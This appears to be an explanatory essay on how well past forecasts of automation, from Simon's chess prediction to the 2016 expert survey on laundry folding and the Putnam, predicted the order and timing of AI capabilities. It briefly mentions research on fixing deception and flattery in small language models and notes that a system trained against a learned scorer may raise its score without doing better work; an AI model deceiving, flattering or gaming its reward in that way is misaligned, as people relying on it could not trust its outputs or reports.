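# Do past errors in forecasting automation show how far to trust forecasts of AI capabilities?

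## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Forecasts of automation are predictions about which human tasks machines will take over, and when. People have published them since the 1950s, and enough of the forecasts made since 2016 about artificial intelligence (AI) have come due that we can start checking them. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers gave a median of 5.5 years for a machine that folds laundry as well as people do, and 35 years for one that wins the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the survey, and Levermore (2023) tabulated these medians. In December 2026, robots could fold clothes reliably in strangers' homes, though mostly more slowly than people, and AI had solved every problem on the December 2025 Putnam.

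In autumn 2026 the American company Sunday put its Memo robot to work folding laundry in 20 homes that were new to it. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reported that it folded 1,860 garments over 121 sessions, without remote human control for 99.8% of the working time. Speed is the weak point. In the company's summer tests, a garment took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds, according to Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026). DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, noted that the French firm Gobano ran a towel-folding robot through an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry at 68% of a human worker's throughput. Some robots are quicker. The firm XYZ cut its folding time from about 50 seconds to about 25, with 96% success, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026).

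Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's AxiomProver system solved all 12 problems on the 86th Putnam mathematics exam, 8 of them within the time limit. The MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) gives a top score of 110 out of 120 among the 4,335 students and a median of 2.

Forecasters use the word milestone for a task described precisely enough that one can later judge whether AI has done it. Small differences in the description can change that judgment. The laundry milestone was to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Without "as fast", one could argue that robots met it in 2026. The Putnam milestone was to do as well as the best human entrants, with no time limit. If it had included the six-hour limit, AxiomProver would have scored below the top student, because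 it solved only eight problems in that time, worth at most 80 points.

### The claim under test

A familiar explanation of the contrast is that people can fold clothes but can't explain how, so they misjudge how hard folding is for a machine. As a general claim about forecasting, this explanation has three parts. The first is that past forecasters underrated the difficulty of tasks that are hard to codify, meaning hard to write down as explicit rules that a machine or a novice could follow. The second is that this error was systematic, meaning that it ran in one direction across many forecasters and decades and was worse for these tasks than for others. The third is that people who forecast AI now are making the same error.

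Each part could be true without the next. Even if forecasters did underestimate how hard it would be to automate seeing, driving and folding, seventy years of predictions will include some misses, and those misses are no evidence about the forecasts that were right or that erred the other way. The Putnam forecast erred the other way, by about 25 years, so one survey contains examples of both errors. Or forecasters may have been too optimistic about everything, including mathematics, in which case codification would not explain their errors.

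If the error was instead systematic, it could still have ended. Forecasters can read the record and correct for the error, perhaps by too much. Engineers may also have changed how they build machines, so that whatever once made these tasks slow to automate no longer does.

If we classify a task as hard to codify because it took a long time to automate, the claim that such tasks are slow to be automated becomes true by definition. The classification has to use a test we can apply before we know the outcome, such as whether skilled people can write instructions that a novice can follow successfully.

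### Rules and examples

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but cannot fully put into words. Folding a T-shirt requires some. Part of the job is easy to codify, because a novice can produce a decent fold from short written instructions: lay the shirt face down, turn in the sides, fold back the sleeves and bring the hem up to the collar. But those instructions start with a shirt lying flat, and the shirt comes out of the basket crumpled, with one sleeve inside out. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University describes how people shake the shirt out, notice where the sleeves are, feel the fabric slip and adjust their grip, almost automatically. Hardly anyone could write instructions for this part of the job.

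*Tacit knowledge and future work debate* (2019), a conference paper by an MIT political economist, cites a dictionary definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that comes from personal experience and not from teaching or books. It traces the term to Michael Polanyi's 1966 idea that we know more than we can tell. The two differ slightly, because people can tell others some of what they learn from experience. A cook may learn that an oven runs hot and then leave a note for the next cook. The inability to tell is what matters for machines. The economist David Autor used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the claim that many tasks are hard to program because people can't explain how they do them. Moravec's paradox is the related claim that reasoning that is hard for people is easy for machines, while movement that is easy for people is hard for machines.

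How much it matters that people can't state the rules they follow depends on how they build the machine. In a programmed system, an engineer states the rules and the machine carries them out, so the machine lacks any rule that nobody can state. To program a folding robot, the engineer would have to specify how a trapped sleeve appears in a camera image, and what the arms should do about it, for every way a sleeve can get trapped. A trained system starts out as a large set of adjustable numbers. Software runs the system on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this many times. Training requires enough examples, with sleeves trapped in enough different ways, but nobody has to state the rule for handling them.

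Tests by the company Sunday give some idea of how much that condition matters. Sunday first trained its model on a broad collection of sensor recordings from people, then tuned it on a small amount of in-house data. Without the broad training, the model succeeded in 96% of folds in the surroundings where the tuning data came from, but in 14% elsewhere. Success elsewhere rose to 90% with about an eighth of the recordings and to 100% with all of them, though each of these rates is based on only 50 trials.

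Training therefore weakens the link between how hard a task is to codify and how hard it is to automate, but probably does not remove it. Systems can train on a large body of written mathematics, while few people have ever had reason to record their hands folding laundry. Tasks also differ in verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably one can check an attempt, and this governs how much a system can learn from practice. AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. To judge folds, Sunday had one annotator grade each video against a rubric (for example, minus one star if matching edges lay more than two inches apart) and a second annotator review the grade.

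Neither task, then, falls clearly on one side of the line. The rubric codifies what a good fold is, but nobody has codified how to make one. Lean codifies what a valid proof is, but mathematicians cannot write down a procedure for finding one. Axiom reports that a staff mathematician had the right idea for one Putnam problem and still could not finish it.

### Dates, order and use

A forecast can go wrong about dates or about sequence. A timing error is the gap between the forecast date and the actual date for one task. An ordering error is a mistake about which of several tasks machines will achieve first. In this invented example, two forecasters date three robot skills:

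| Task | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort post | 2012 | 2018 | 2016 |
| Fold towels | 2014 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Iron shirts | 2016 | 2020 | 2020 |

Forecaster A predicts events in the right order but dates each one four years too early. Forecaster B is off by only one year on average but wrongly expects robots to fold towels before they sort post. Adding four years to all of A's dates would correct them, but no uniform shift would correct B's because the order would still be wrong.

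The claim about codification is mostly about the order in which tasks are automated. If every forecast since the 1950s had been ten years too early, the timing error would be large, but it would not support the idea that forecasters misjudge tacit skills in particular. The laundry and Putnam answers were wrong about both timing and order, since laundry ran later than respondents expected and the Putnam came earlier, reversing the order they expected. Grace (2017), the survey's lead author, listed the Putnam as one of only four tasks out of 32 that respondents did not expect AI to do within ten years, whichever way they were asked.

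Levermore found a simple way to separate errors in timing from errors in order. Multiplying all the forecast dates by the same factor changes their timing but keeps the tasks in the same order. Randomly reassigning the same dates among the tasks destroys that order. Whichever change reduces the forecasts' accuracy more suggests whether their value lay in the timing or the order.

People close to a system also misjudge which problems are harder for it. Axiom's staff had thought that two of the Putnam problems, one about a game and one in plane geometry, were beyond AxiomProver's reach, but it solved both. In a calculus problem, a step that people find simple took more than 60 lines of Lean.

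Most of the survey's questions were about capability. A capability forecast predicts that some AI system will be able to do a stated task by a stated date. Deployment is regular use in the world, which can come years after capability. Sunday compares this to aviation, where the Wright brothers flew for twelve seconds in 1903 and the first scheduled airline began service in 1914. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities from early 2026, rates tasks on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. It placed assembling IKEA furniture at the lowest step and picking varied items in warehouses at the highest. Among household tasks, laundry folding and tidying were closest to real use.

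Scoring a capability forecast against deployment will make it look too early, often unfairly. The 2016 survey asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders cannot observe this, so Levermore counted only public achievements and accepted that the count was probably too low.

Robots can also be deployed before they reach the milestone. Gobano's robot folds at 68% of a worker's pace, so in an 18-hour shift it folds about as much as a person would in 12 hours, and a laundry may well want that. The scope of a forecast needs the same care. "Robots will fold clothes" has been a much more accurate forecast than "robots will do the laundry" because, according to Fung, no robot can reliably manage the whole job, from sorting and loading to hanging and ironing.

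### Scoring a forecast

The median respondent to the survey saw an even chance of success within 5.5 years. Even if a forecaster had perfect judgement, about half of such dates would pass without the event, so a fair score has to use the probabilities.

The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Say a forecaster gives an 80% chance that robots will fold towels by the end of 2018 and a 30% chance that they will iron shirts by then. In the invented history above, the towels come true and the shirts do not:

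Squared gaps: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065

A perfect score is 0. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and according to Levermore, guessing at random between 0 and 100% scores 0.33. Squaring the error penalizes confident misses more heavily. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.36.

The Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions. If one milestone in ten comes true, a person who knows nothing about any of them can score 0.09 by giving each a 10% chance. The score is also the same whether a forecaster expected too much or too little, so a bad score alone cannot reveal a consistent error in one direction.

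Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If those events happen only 40% of the time, the forecasters expected too much too soon. To test the claim about codification, one would measure calibration separately for tasks that are hard to codify and for other tasks, and check whether events happen less often than forecast in only one group.

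Checking whether events happen as often as forecasters predicted takes many forecasts, and few are available. When Levermore scored the survey in 2023, respondents had given seven of the milestones between a 50% and 89% chance, and only one a higher chance. The success rate for that one milestone could only be 0% or 100%. A single surprise proves little for the same reason. Respondents gave AI only a 10% chance of reaching the Putnam milestone within 15 years, and it did so in under ten, but about one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen.

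The last term is reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. Suppose someone wants to know whether a forecast for shirt-ironing robots is too early. She might look at every household chore that engineers have tried to automate and find, say, that eight out of ten arrived later than forecast. Or she might look only at chores attempted with trained robots and find three cases, one of them late. Most of the machines in the wider class worked on different principles, but the narrower class has very few cases. Her estimate of the risk of delay is 80% or 33% depending on which class she uses, and she can't settle that choice by calculation.

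## Theories of which tasks machines find hard

To choose a reference class for automation, a forecaster needs a view of what makes tasks similarly hard for machines. One theory is that machines struggle with tasks that people do by following rules they can't state. Another is that skills people evolved long ago, such as sight and movement, are harder for machines than recent ones such as algebra. A newer theory is that tasks are harder to automate when their results are hard to check. Some researchers think no such theory works. Each theory implies an order in which machines should learn to do tasks, which forecasters can compare with the order in which they did.

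### Rules that nobody can state

Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) was mainly about human knowledge. The MIT economist Michael Piore notes in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work* that its examples ranged from riding a bicycle to recognizing a face. David Autor turned Polanyi's idea into a claim about computers, which he explains with the bicycle example in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). A child learns to ride by trial and error without needing to know the physics of gyroscopes, but before AI a programmer would have had to spell out every step for a robot.

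As a forecasting rule, this puts tasks in order of how completely people can write down the method. Bookkeeping comes early, while jokes and persuasive arguments come late or never. The argument runs in four steps:

1. People cannot state the rules they follow in some task.
2. Programmers can only program rules that somebody can state.
3. So nobody can program the task.
4. So nobody can automate it.

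The last step also depends on the premise that programming is the only way to automate something. That was nearly true in 1966, but it stopped being true once engineers could train systems on examples. One of Polanyi's examples was recognizing a face, which phones now do to unlock for their owners, and no one had to explain how people do it.

Autor's 2014 paper, which named the paradox, described two ways around it. Engineers could simplify the surroundings so that the machine needed less judgement, or they could let it infer the rules from examples. Autor was cautious about learning from examples. He reported that some computer scientists expected it to reach human level as data and computing power grew, while others thought it would be right on average but miss important exceptions. Piore attributes a stronger position to him, that machines would never fully substitute for tacit knowledge.

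Simplifying the job has a long history too. Piore recounts Karl Marx's argument that nobody could have mechanized a pin maker's craft directly, but that once manufacturers split it into steps such as pulling and cutting the wire, an engineer could imagine a machine for each one. Folding towels is a modern example, since towels, unlike shirts, are flat rectangles, and an industrial laundry supplies them by the thousand. Nikitas (2026), in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*, reports that Gobano announced a 99.5% success rate for its robot in such a laundry.

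By 2024 Autor had changed his emphasis. He called AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" and described its capabilities as the inverse of earlier computing, good at judgement but unreliable with facts and numbers. This reversed rule did badly as a forecast, since AxiomProver solved every Putnam problem less than two years later. A trained model doesn't have to follow rules reliably if an ordinary program rejects every output that breaks them. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides from March, still uses the contrast between explicit and tacit knowledge to separate AI from traditional computing. The contrast works well for that purpose, but both the original rule and its reverse have failed to predict which capabilities arrive first.

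The original rule is also hard to apply because some skills may be impossible to codify, while others may be uncodified only because nobody has needed to write them down. Piore regards it as an open question which kind tacit knowledge is. He describes factory workers who take over a new machine from its engineers, come to understand it in their own way, and then have great trouble explaining what they do. A forecaster in 1990 could have seen that trouble without being able to tell whether the skill was impossible to codify or just uncodified, and the two cases call for different predictions of when machines will acquire it.

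### Skills that evolution has had time to improve

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out his paradox in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives the history and arithmetic behind it. By 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

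His explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. People don't notice how good they are at seeing because everyone can do it. His theory implies that machines will master recently evolved skills before ancient ones.

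Moravec also tried to measure the gap. He compared the circuits of the retina with computer-vision programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match one retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain. He reckoned that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Computing had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold gap would close in forty years, around 2031.

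Moravec's essay predicted that robots would do housework decades before they could reason like people, which isn't the order that people now draw from his paradox. He expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought that some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Robots that learn from experience would follow by 2020, robots that rehearse a task in simulation by 2030, and robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. The reasoning programs of his day needed small amounts of clean information, and he thought that progress on them would have to wait until robots could supply it in usable form. Engineers instead trained language models on text that people had already written, which didn't require robots.

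The household robots Moravec predicted are late. In August 2026, about sixteen years after the end of the first decade in his forecast, companies had only just begun to promise machines that do laundry and tidy the living room, and to take pre-orders for them (Ghoshal, 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*). A company has since said that its robot Taku can load washers, fold towels and chop vegetables (ABC News, 2026, *Meet Taku*), which is still some way from cooking a gourmet meal.

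He also listed neural nets, the forerunners of today's trained systems, among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s. Yet he imagined a second generation of robots that would raise numerical weights after success and lower them after failure, and a third that would practise in a simulated kitchen. Both are now standard ways to train robots. He foresaw much of the method but misjudged which research community would develop it.

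### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought the evolutionary explanation was only partly right, because an ability's age alone does not predict how hard it is for machines. Communication is old, for example, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) starts instead from how much information evolution could have stored.

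The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each one stores an eight-bit number, like a weight in an artificial neural network, the total is about 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. The brain would then hold about 250,000 times as much information as the genome, so genes cannot list the strength of each connection. They can specify only the brain's general layout, the way it learns and some basic instincts, and people learn the rest during their lives.

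How much learning is that? Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times per second, so Erdil credits the brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, about the same as one Nvidia H100 chip. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds by the age of 30:

Low estimate: 10¹⁴ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ operations
High estimate: 10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁵ operations

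Leading AI systems already use more computation than this, and much more data than a person ever sees. Erdil concludes that where people still do better, the brain must have a better learning method. He expects that advantage in skills that are both old and important for survival, because natural selection is slow and improves only skills that help animals survive. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication doesn't meet the second, because being good at it is little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it, and general reasoning evolved too recently to meet the first.

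Moravec argues that the brain contains a billion years of experience that machines lack. Erdil thinks the brain is instead a very good learner, and that a worse learner can catch up if it gets enough examples. Sunday's folding tests fit Erdil's view well, since more recordings of people led to more success in unfamiliar surroundings.

The information argument is weaker than its numbers make it seem. It rules out genes storing the brain's connections one by one, but a short set of instructions can generate much useful wiring. A foal walks within hours of birth, with hardly any time to learn. Erdil allows for inborn instincts, but if much of walking is among them, genes supply part of the skill itself as well as the ability to learn it.

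The most original part of Erdil's argument is his explanation of why the paradox surprises people. Natural selection tends to remove differences, so people vary little in skills that have been evolving for a long time and a lot in recent ones. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another's. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so chess looks harder than speaking, and speaking looks harder than moving one's muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. His forecasting rule is that the larger the gap between the median person and the best after equal training, the sooner AI will do the task.

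Forecasters can measure that gap in advance, which they can't do with what most theories in this area rely on. But the gap can conflict with the rest of Erdil's argument. Surgeons presumably differ a good deal in skill after the same training, which suggests surgery should be automated earlier, yet Erdil expects it to be automated late because it needs dexterity. He calls the gap one signal among many.

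His list, from 27 December 2024, has four groups of tasks that he expected AI to automate early, at least in part:

- abstract reasoning in mathematics and scientific research, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- large parts of senior management, mainly by making managers more productive

He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer.

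Two years later, mathematics and software have gone as Erdil expected. AI has settled open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines into another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Results in scientific research are mixed. Systems produce songs, pictures and book-length stories on request, but Erdil set no standard for when art would count as automated. His management forecast is nearly unfalsifiable, since almost any useful software makes managers more productive. As for the tasks he expected to be automated late, robots can now handle towels and T-shirts, but Epoch AI still rated furniture assembly as early research, so robot plumbers are probably not close.

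No task that Erdil predicted would come late has overtaken one he predicted would come early, but this is less impressive than it looks. If we count only mathematics and software as settled and compare each with the three manual trades, he has six correct pairs, but all six reflect the same fact, that software advanced faster than robots. This was already partly visible when he wrote, because OpenAI had released a model trained to reason through mathematics and programming problems three months earlier.

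Ancient skills that a machine can exercise without a body, such as recognizing objects, would provide better evidence. Object recognition is hundreds of millions of years old, survival depended on it, and nearly everyone is good at it, so both Moravec's rule and the gap rule predict that machines would master it late. Yet Erdil notes that programs matched people at outlining the objects in photographs in the 2010s, years before AI could match the best students at proving theorems. His argument fits this case only because he adds that abundant data can compensate for a worse learning method, and there are billions of photographs. The correct prediction here comes from the amount of data, because evolutionary history alone gives the wrong order.

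### The quadrants that researchers leave out

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether. Nobody has ever tested it, Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out, and he argues that it seems true because of which tasks AI researchers talk about. A proper test would sample tasks of every kind and compare their difficulty for people with their difficulty for machines. His examples fill four boxes:

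| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers have little to say about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. They discuss tasks like soccer, which is easier for people, and web search, which is easier for machines. Suppose there were 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Knowing that a task is easy for people would then reveal nothing about whether it is easy for machines, since half of the tasks that are easy for people would be easy for machines too. But if researchers ignored the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task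 that is easy for one would be hard for the other. This selection alone would make the paradox look like a law of nature.

This is a good argument against the evidence for the paradox, but it does not prove the paradox false. Nobody knows how many tasks belong in each box, or how to count them (is "tic-tac-toe" one task, and "soccer" another?). Forecasters only need to know which of the tasks machines cannot do now will come next, and all of those are in the right-hand column by definition. A rule could be useless across the whole table and still help within that column. Testing this would require fixing a list of unsolved tasks in advance and waiting to see which ones machines can do first.

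Computer vision is the closest thing to such a test, and Narayanan emphasizes it. People used to cite vision as a standard example of the paradox, but they stopped after object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers trained neural networks on graphics chips. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. A forecaster in 2010 could not have used the paradox to predict that vision would soon improve while folding clothes would take another decade and a half. Narayanan concludes that a breakthrough in robotics could likewise come tomorrow, even though people who trust the paradox find it reassuring.

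Narayanan is equally doubtful about the other half of Moravec's paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks from a complete list of rules. Such programs worked in closed domains like chess, where the rules are fixed and known, but broke down in the real world because they lacked common sense. Narayanan suggests that machines may not be able to learn abstract reasoning as a separate skill, without everything that animal brains learned first. He wrote that reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research is "still very much unsolved".

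Later results in 2026 support part of that. In mathematics, AI did much better than the comparison with chess would suggest. The rules of proof are fixed, but nobody gives the solver the right concepts, and finding them is a large part of what mathematicians do. In AI research, results varied with the kind of question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to fix in small language models, such as deception and flattery, each with a way to measure it. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions with no such measure. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally written the questions rejected both results.

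Two questions are a very small sample, but the split roughly fits Narayanan's own tentative explanation. He writes that AI became good at chess because a program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won, whereas nobody can give instant, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. By that explanation, "open-ended" is too broad a label for what remains hard, since the agents did well at research wherever someone had built a measure of success.

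He advises people to stop predicting capabilities and watch deployment instead, because it is slow enough to leave time to react. Factories took 40 years to switch from steam to electric power, and Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. That may be sound advice for a government, but it doesn't help someone who has to predict which task machines will be able to do next.

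### What someone can check

If feedback is what matters, one can build a forecasting rule on it. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, does so. Jason Wei, an AI researcher who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, observes that many tasks take much longer to do than to check. A Sudoku puzzle takes many attempts to solve and moments to verify. Other tasks are the reverse: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, and finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions:

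- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one solution takes seconds
- many checks can run at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality
- the check can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them

The reason is how reinforcement learning works. A system makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and the system adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When attempts can be scored quickly and accurately, the system can make more adjustments, each in a better direction. Wei's main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size. Wei also thinks the speed of this loop explains why progress has been so much faster on digital tasks than on physical ones, where each attempt takes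 longer.

OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy made the same point in a November 2025 text that MarketNews reposted. He argued that traditional software easily automates tasks people can specify, while trained software easily automates tasks whose results they can verify. When nobody can verify the results, a system has to rely on imitating people or on skills that happen to carry over from other training. He therefore expected creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

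Engineers no longer have to codify how to do a task, but if they want a machine to practise by itself, they do have to codify how to check the result. For proofs, the software Lean can do the checking. Polanyi's problem returns with novels, because readers can tell a good one from a bad one but cannot state the test they use. Developers can train a second system to imitate readers' ratings and use it to score the novels, but its scores only approximate readers' judgments, and the system in training may learn to raise its score without writing better novels.

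One reason to be careful with the law comes from computer science. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but most experts believe that no method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Narayanan counts thousands of such problems among the things that are hard for both people and machines. Being able to check answers quickly is therefore not enough to make a problem solvable in practice. Wei allows for this by restricting his prediction to tasks that are "possible to solve", but forecasters often don't know in advance which tasks those are.

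The other problem is selection, much as with Moravec's paradox. Wei supports the law by noting that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but he adds that a benchmark can hardly become popular unless it is easy to check. The sample therefore contains almost no hard-to-verify tasks and cannot show that AI does worse on them. Even if AI did master a task that nobody can check, people would have trouble agreeing that it had.

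### Five tasks, ranked

The table illustrates the differences by ranking five tasks in the order they should come, from first (1) to last (5). An equals sign marks a tie. The final column gives the rough date when machines handled ordinary cases about as well as a capable person or, for proofs, the best students.

| Task | Codification | Evolution | Verifiability | Actual order so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
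| Proving theorems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (2025) |
| Translating | 2 | 2= | 2= | 1 (late 2010s) |
| Driving | 3 | 4= | 4 | 2 (early 2020s, in some cities) |
| Folding laundry | 4 | 4= | 2= | 4 (2026, slowly) |
| Writing a novel | 5 | 2= | 5 | No agreed date |

The codification column applies Autor's test of how much of a task's method a programmer could have written down. The rules of inference are complete, so a program can in principle list every possible proof, however long that takes. Grammars and dictionaries cover part of translation, and traffic law covers part of driving. The written rules for folding clothes amount to a few lines about sleeves and hems, and there are almost none for writing novels.

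The evolution column follows Moravec and Erdil, who treat language as a recent ability and seeing and handling things as ancient ones. Verifiability is a rough count of how many of Wei's five conditions each task meets. Software can score a translation instantly by comparing it with a human one, though the score is noisy. People agree fairly well on what a good fold looks like, but each attempt takes minutes. Crashes are unmistakable but rare, so telling a safe driver from a slightly safer one takes a huge number of miles.

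The four tasks with dates form six pairs, and one can ask which rule puts each pair in the right order.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codification | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Evolution | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Verifiability | 2 | 3 | 1 |

On this count, verifiability explains the record worst and codification, the oldest theory, explains it best, but this result is unreliable because it depends on how the tasks are defined and ranked. All three rules are marked wrong for putting proofs ahead of translation and driving. If proving theorems means the textbook logic that programs could already do in 1965, proofs came first and codification gets all six pairs right. Piore remarks that one could almost call language tacit knowledge, since native speakers don't learn it from rules and no grammar captures it. If language is tacit, translation belongs behind driving and folding, and codification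 gets only two pairs right instead of four.

Verifiability explains recent developments better. Wei's law concerns reinforcement learning, which developers only recently got to work on a wide range of tasks. Translation improved earlier and by a different method, in which developers trained systems on enormous numbers of sentences that people had already translated. Since reinforcement learning took hold, AI has gone from high-school contests to open research problems, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents, working without a measure of success, fell short. Codification can't explain that difference, because nobody has written down how to do either kind of research.

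The quantity of recorded examples, which Erdil includes in his account, fits the five tasks better than any of the three rules. Translation had the most examples and folding the least, which alone puts five of the six pairs in the right order. But this explanation is also the easiest to reach after the fact, so the fit is weak evidence without a separate test. Rare languages offer a partial one. According to Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, Wei said in a Stanford talk that AI was superhuman at competition mathematics but struggled to translate rare languages. The investment firm gives the Alaskan language Tlingit as its example and attributes the contrast to verification. But for a person who knows both languages, a translation into Tlingit is no harder to check than one into French, although there are far fewer such people for Tlingit and far less text.

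Writing a novel would best distinguish between the rules. The rules based on evolution and the supply of examples both imply that machines should master it early, while those based on codification and verifiability imply that they should master it last. AI can already produce text of that length, so we may already have the answer, but critics would have to confirm it, and they have no agreed test for doing so.

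## Published predictions by AI researchers and their critics

Predictions published beforehand are a fairer test of whether people underrated tacit skills than rankings of tasks made once the results were known. The record starts in 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, which gave artificial intelligence its name, started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Polanyi argued more or less the opposite in his book eleven years later.

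The four organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop thought that in two months ten men could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including the use of language. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) remark that such plausible predictions have rarely turned out so wrong. The organisers knew as well as anyone what computers could do. Computers were already doing calculations that had once required skilled workers, and nothing the organisers had seen suggested that parsing an English sentence would be much harder.

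The predictions people quote to show that AI's pioneers repeated this mistake for the next twenty years look rather different in context. In the usual account, the pioneers thought reasoning was the hard part of intelligence and that seeing, moving and talking were the easy part.

### Simon's dates and Simon's order

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, made four predictions for the next ten years in a talk at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, that a computer would write music that critics valued, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of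 computer programs.

The chess prediction is the easiest of these to score. The best programs of 1968 played well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an online list of failed AI forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 30 years later than predicted.

People cite this miss as proof that AI researchers underrate human skill, but chess is about as easy to codify as a task can be. The rules fit on a page, and a program could in principle check every line of play. The obstacle was quantity. A position offers about 30 legal moves, and a game lasts about 40 moves a side, or 80 in all:

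Lines of play: 30⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹¹⁸

Simon and Newell hoped to reduce the number of positions a chess program had to examine by using heuristics, rules of thumb that tell it which moves to ignore. Strong players can't fully explain how they know which moves to ignore, so chess did involve some tacit knowledge. Deep Blue largely avoided the need for that knowledge by examining about 200 million positions a second. The best-known error in AI forecasting was therefore an error about timing, on a task with completely explicit rules, which counts against blaming such errors on tacit knowledge.

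Chess did encourage a different mistake, about what success at the game would reveal. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1983 recollection that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected the essence of great chess to reveal the core of human thought. Deep Blue's victory did not reveal it.

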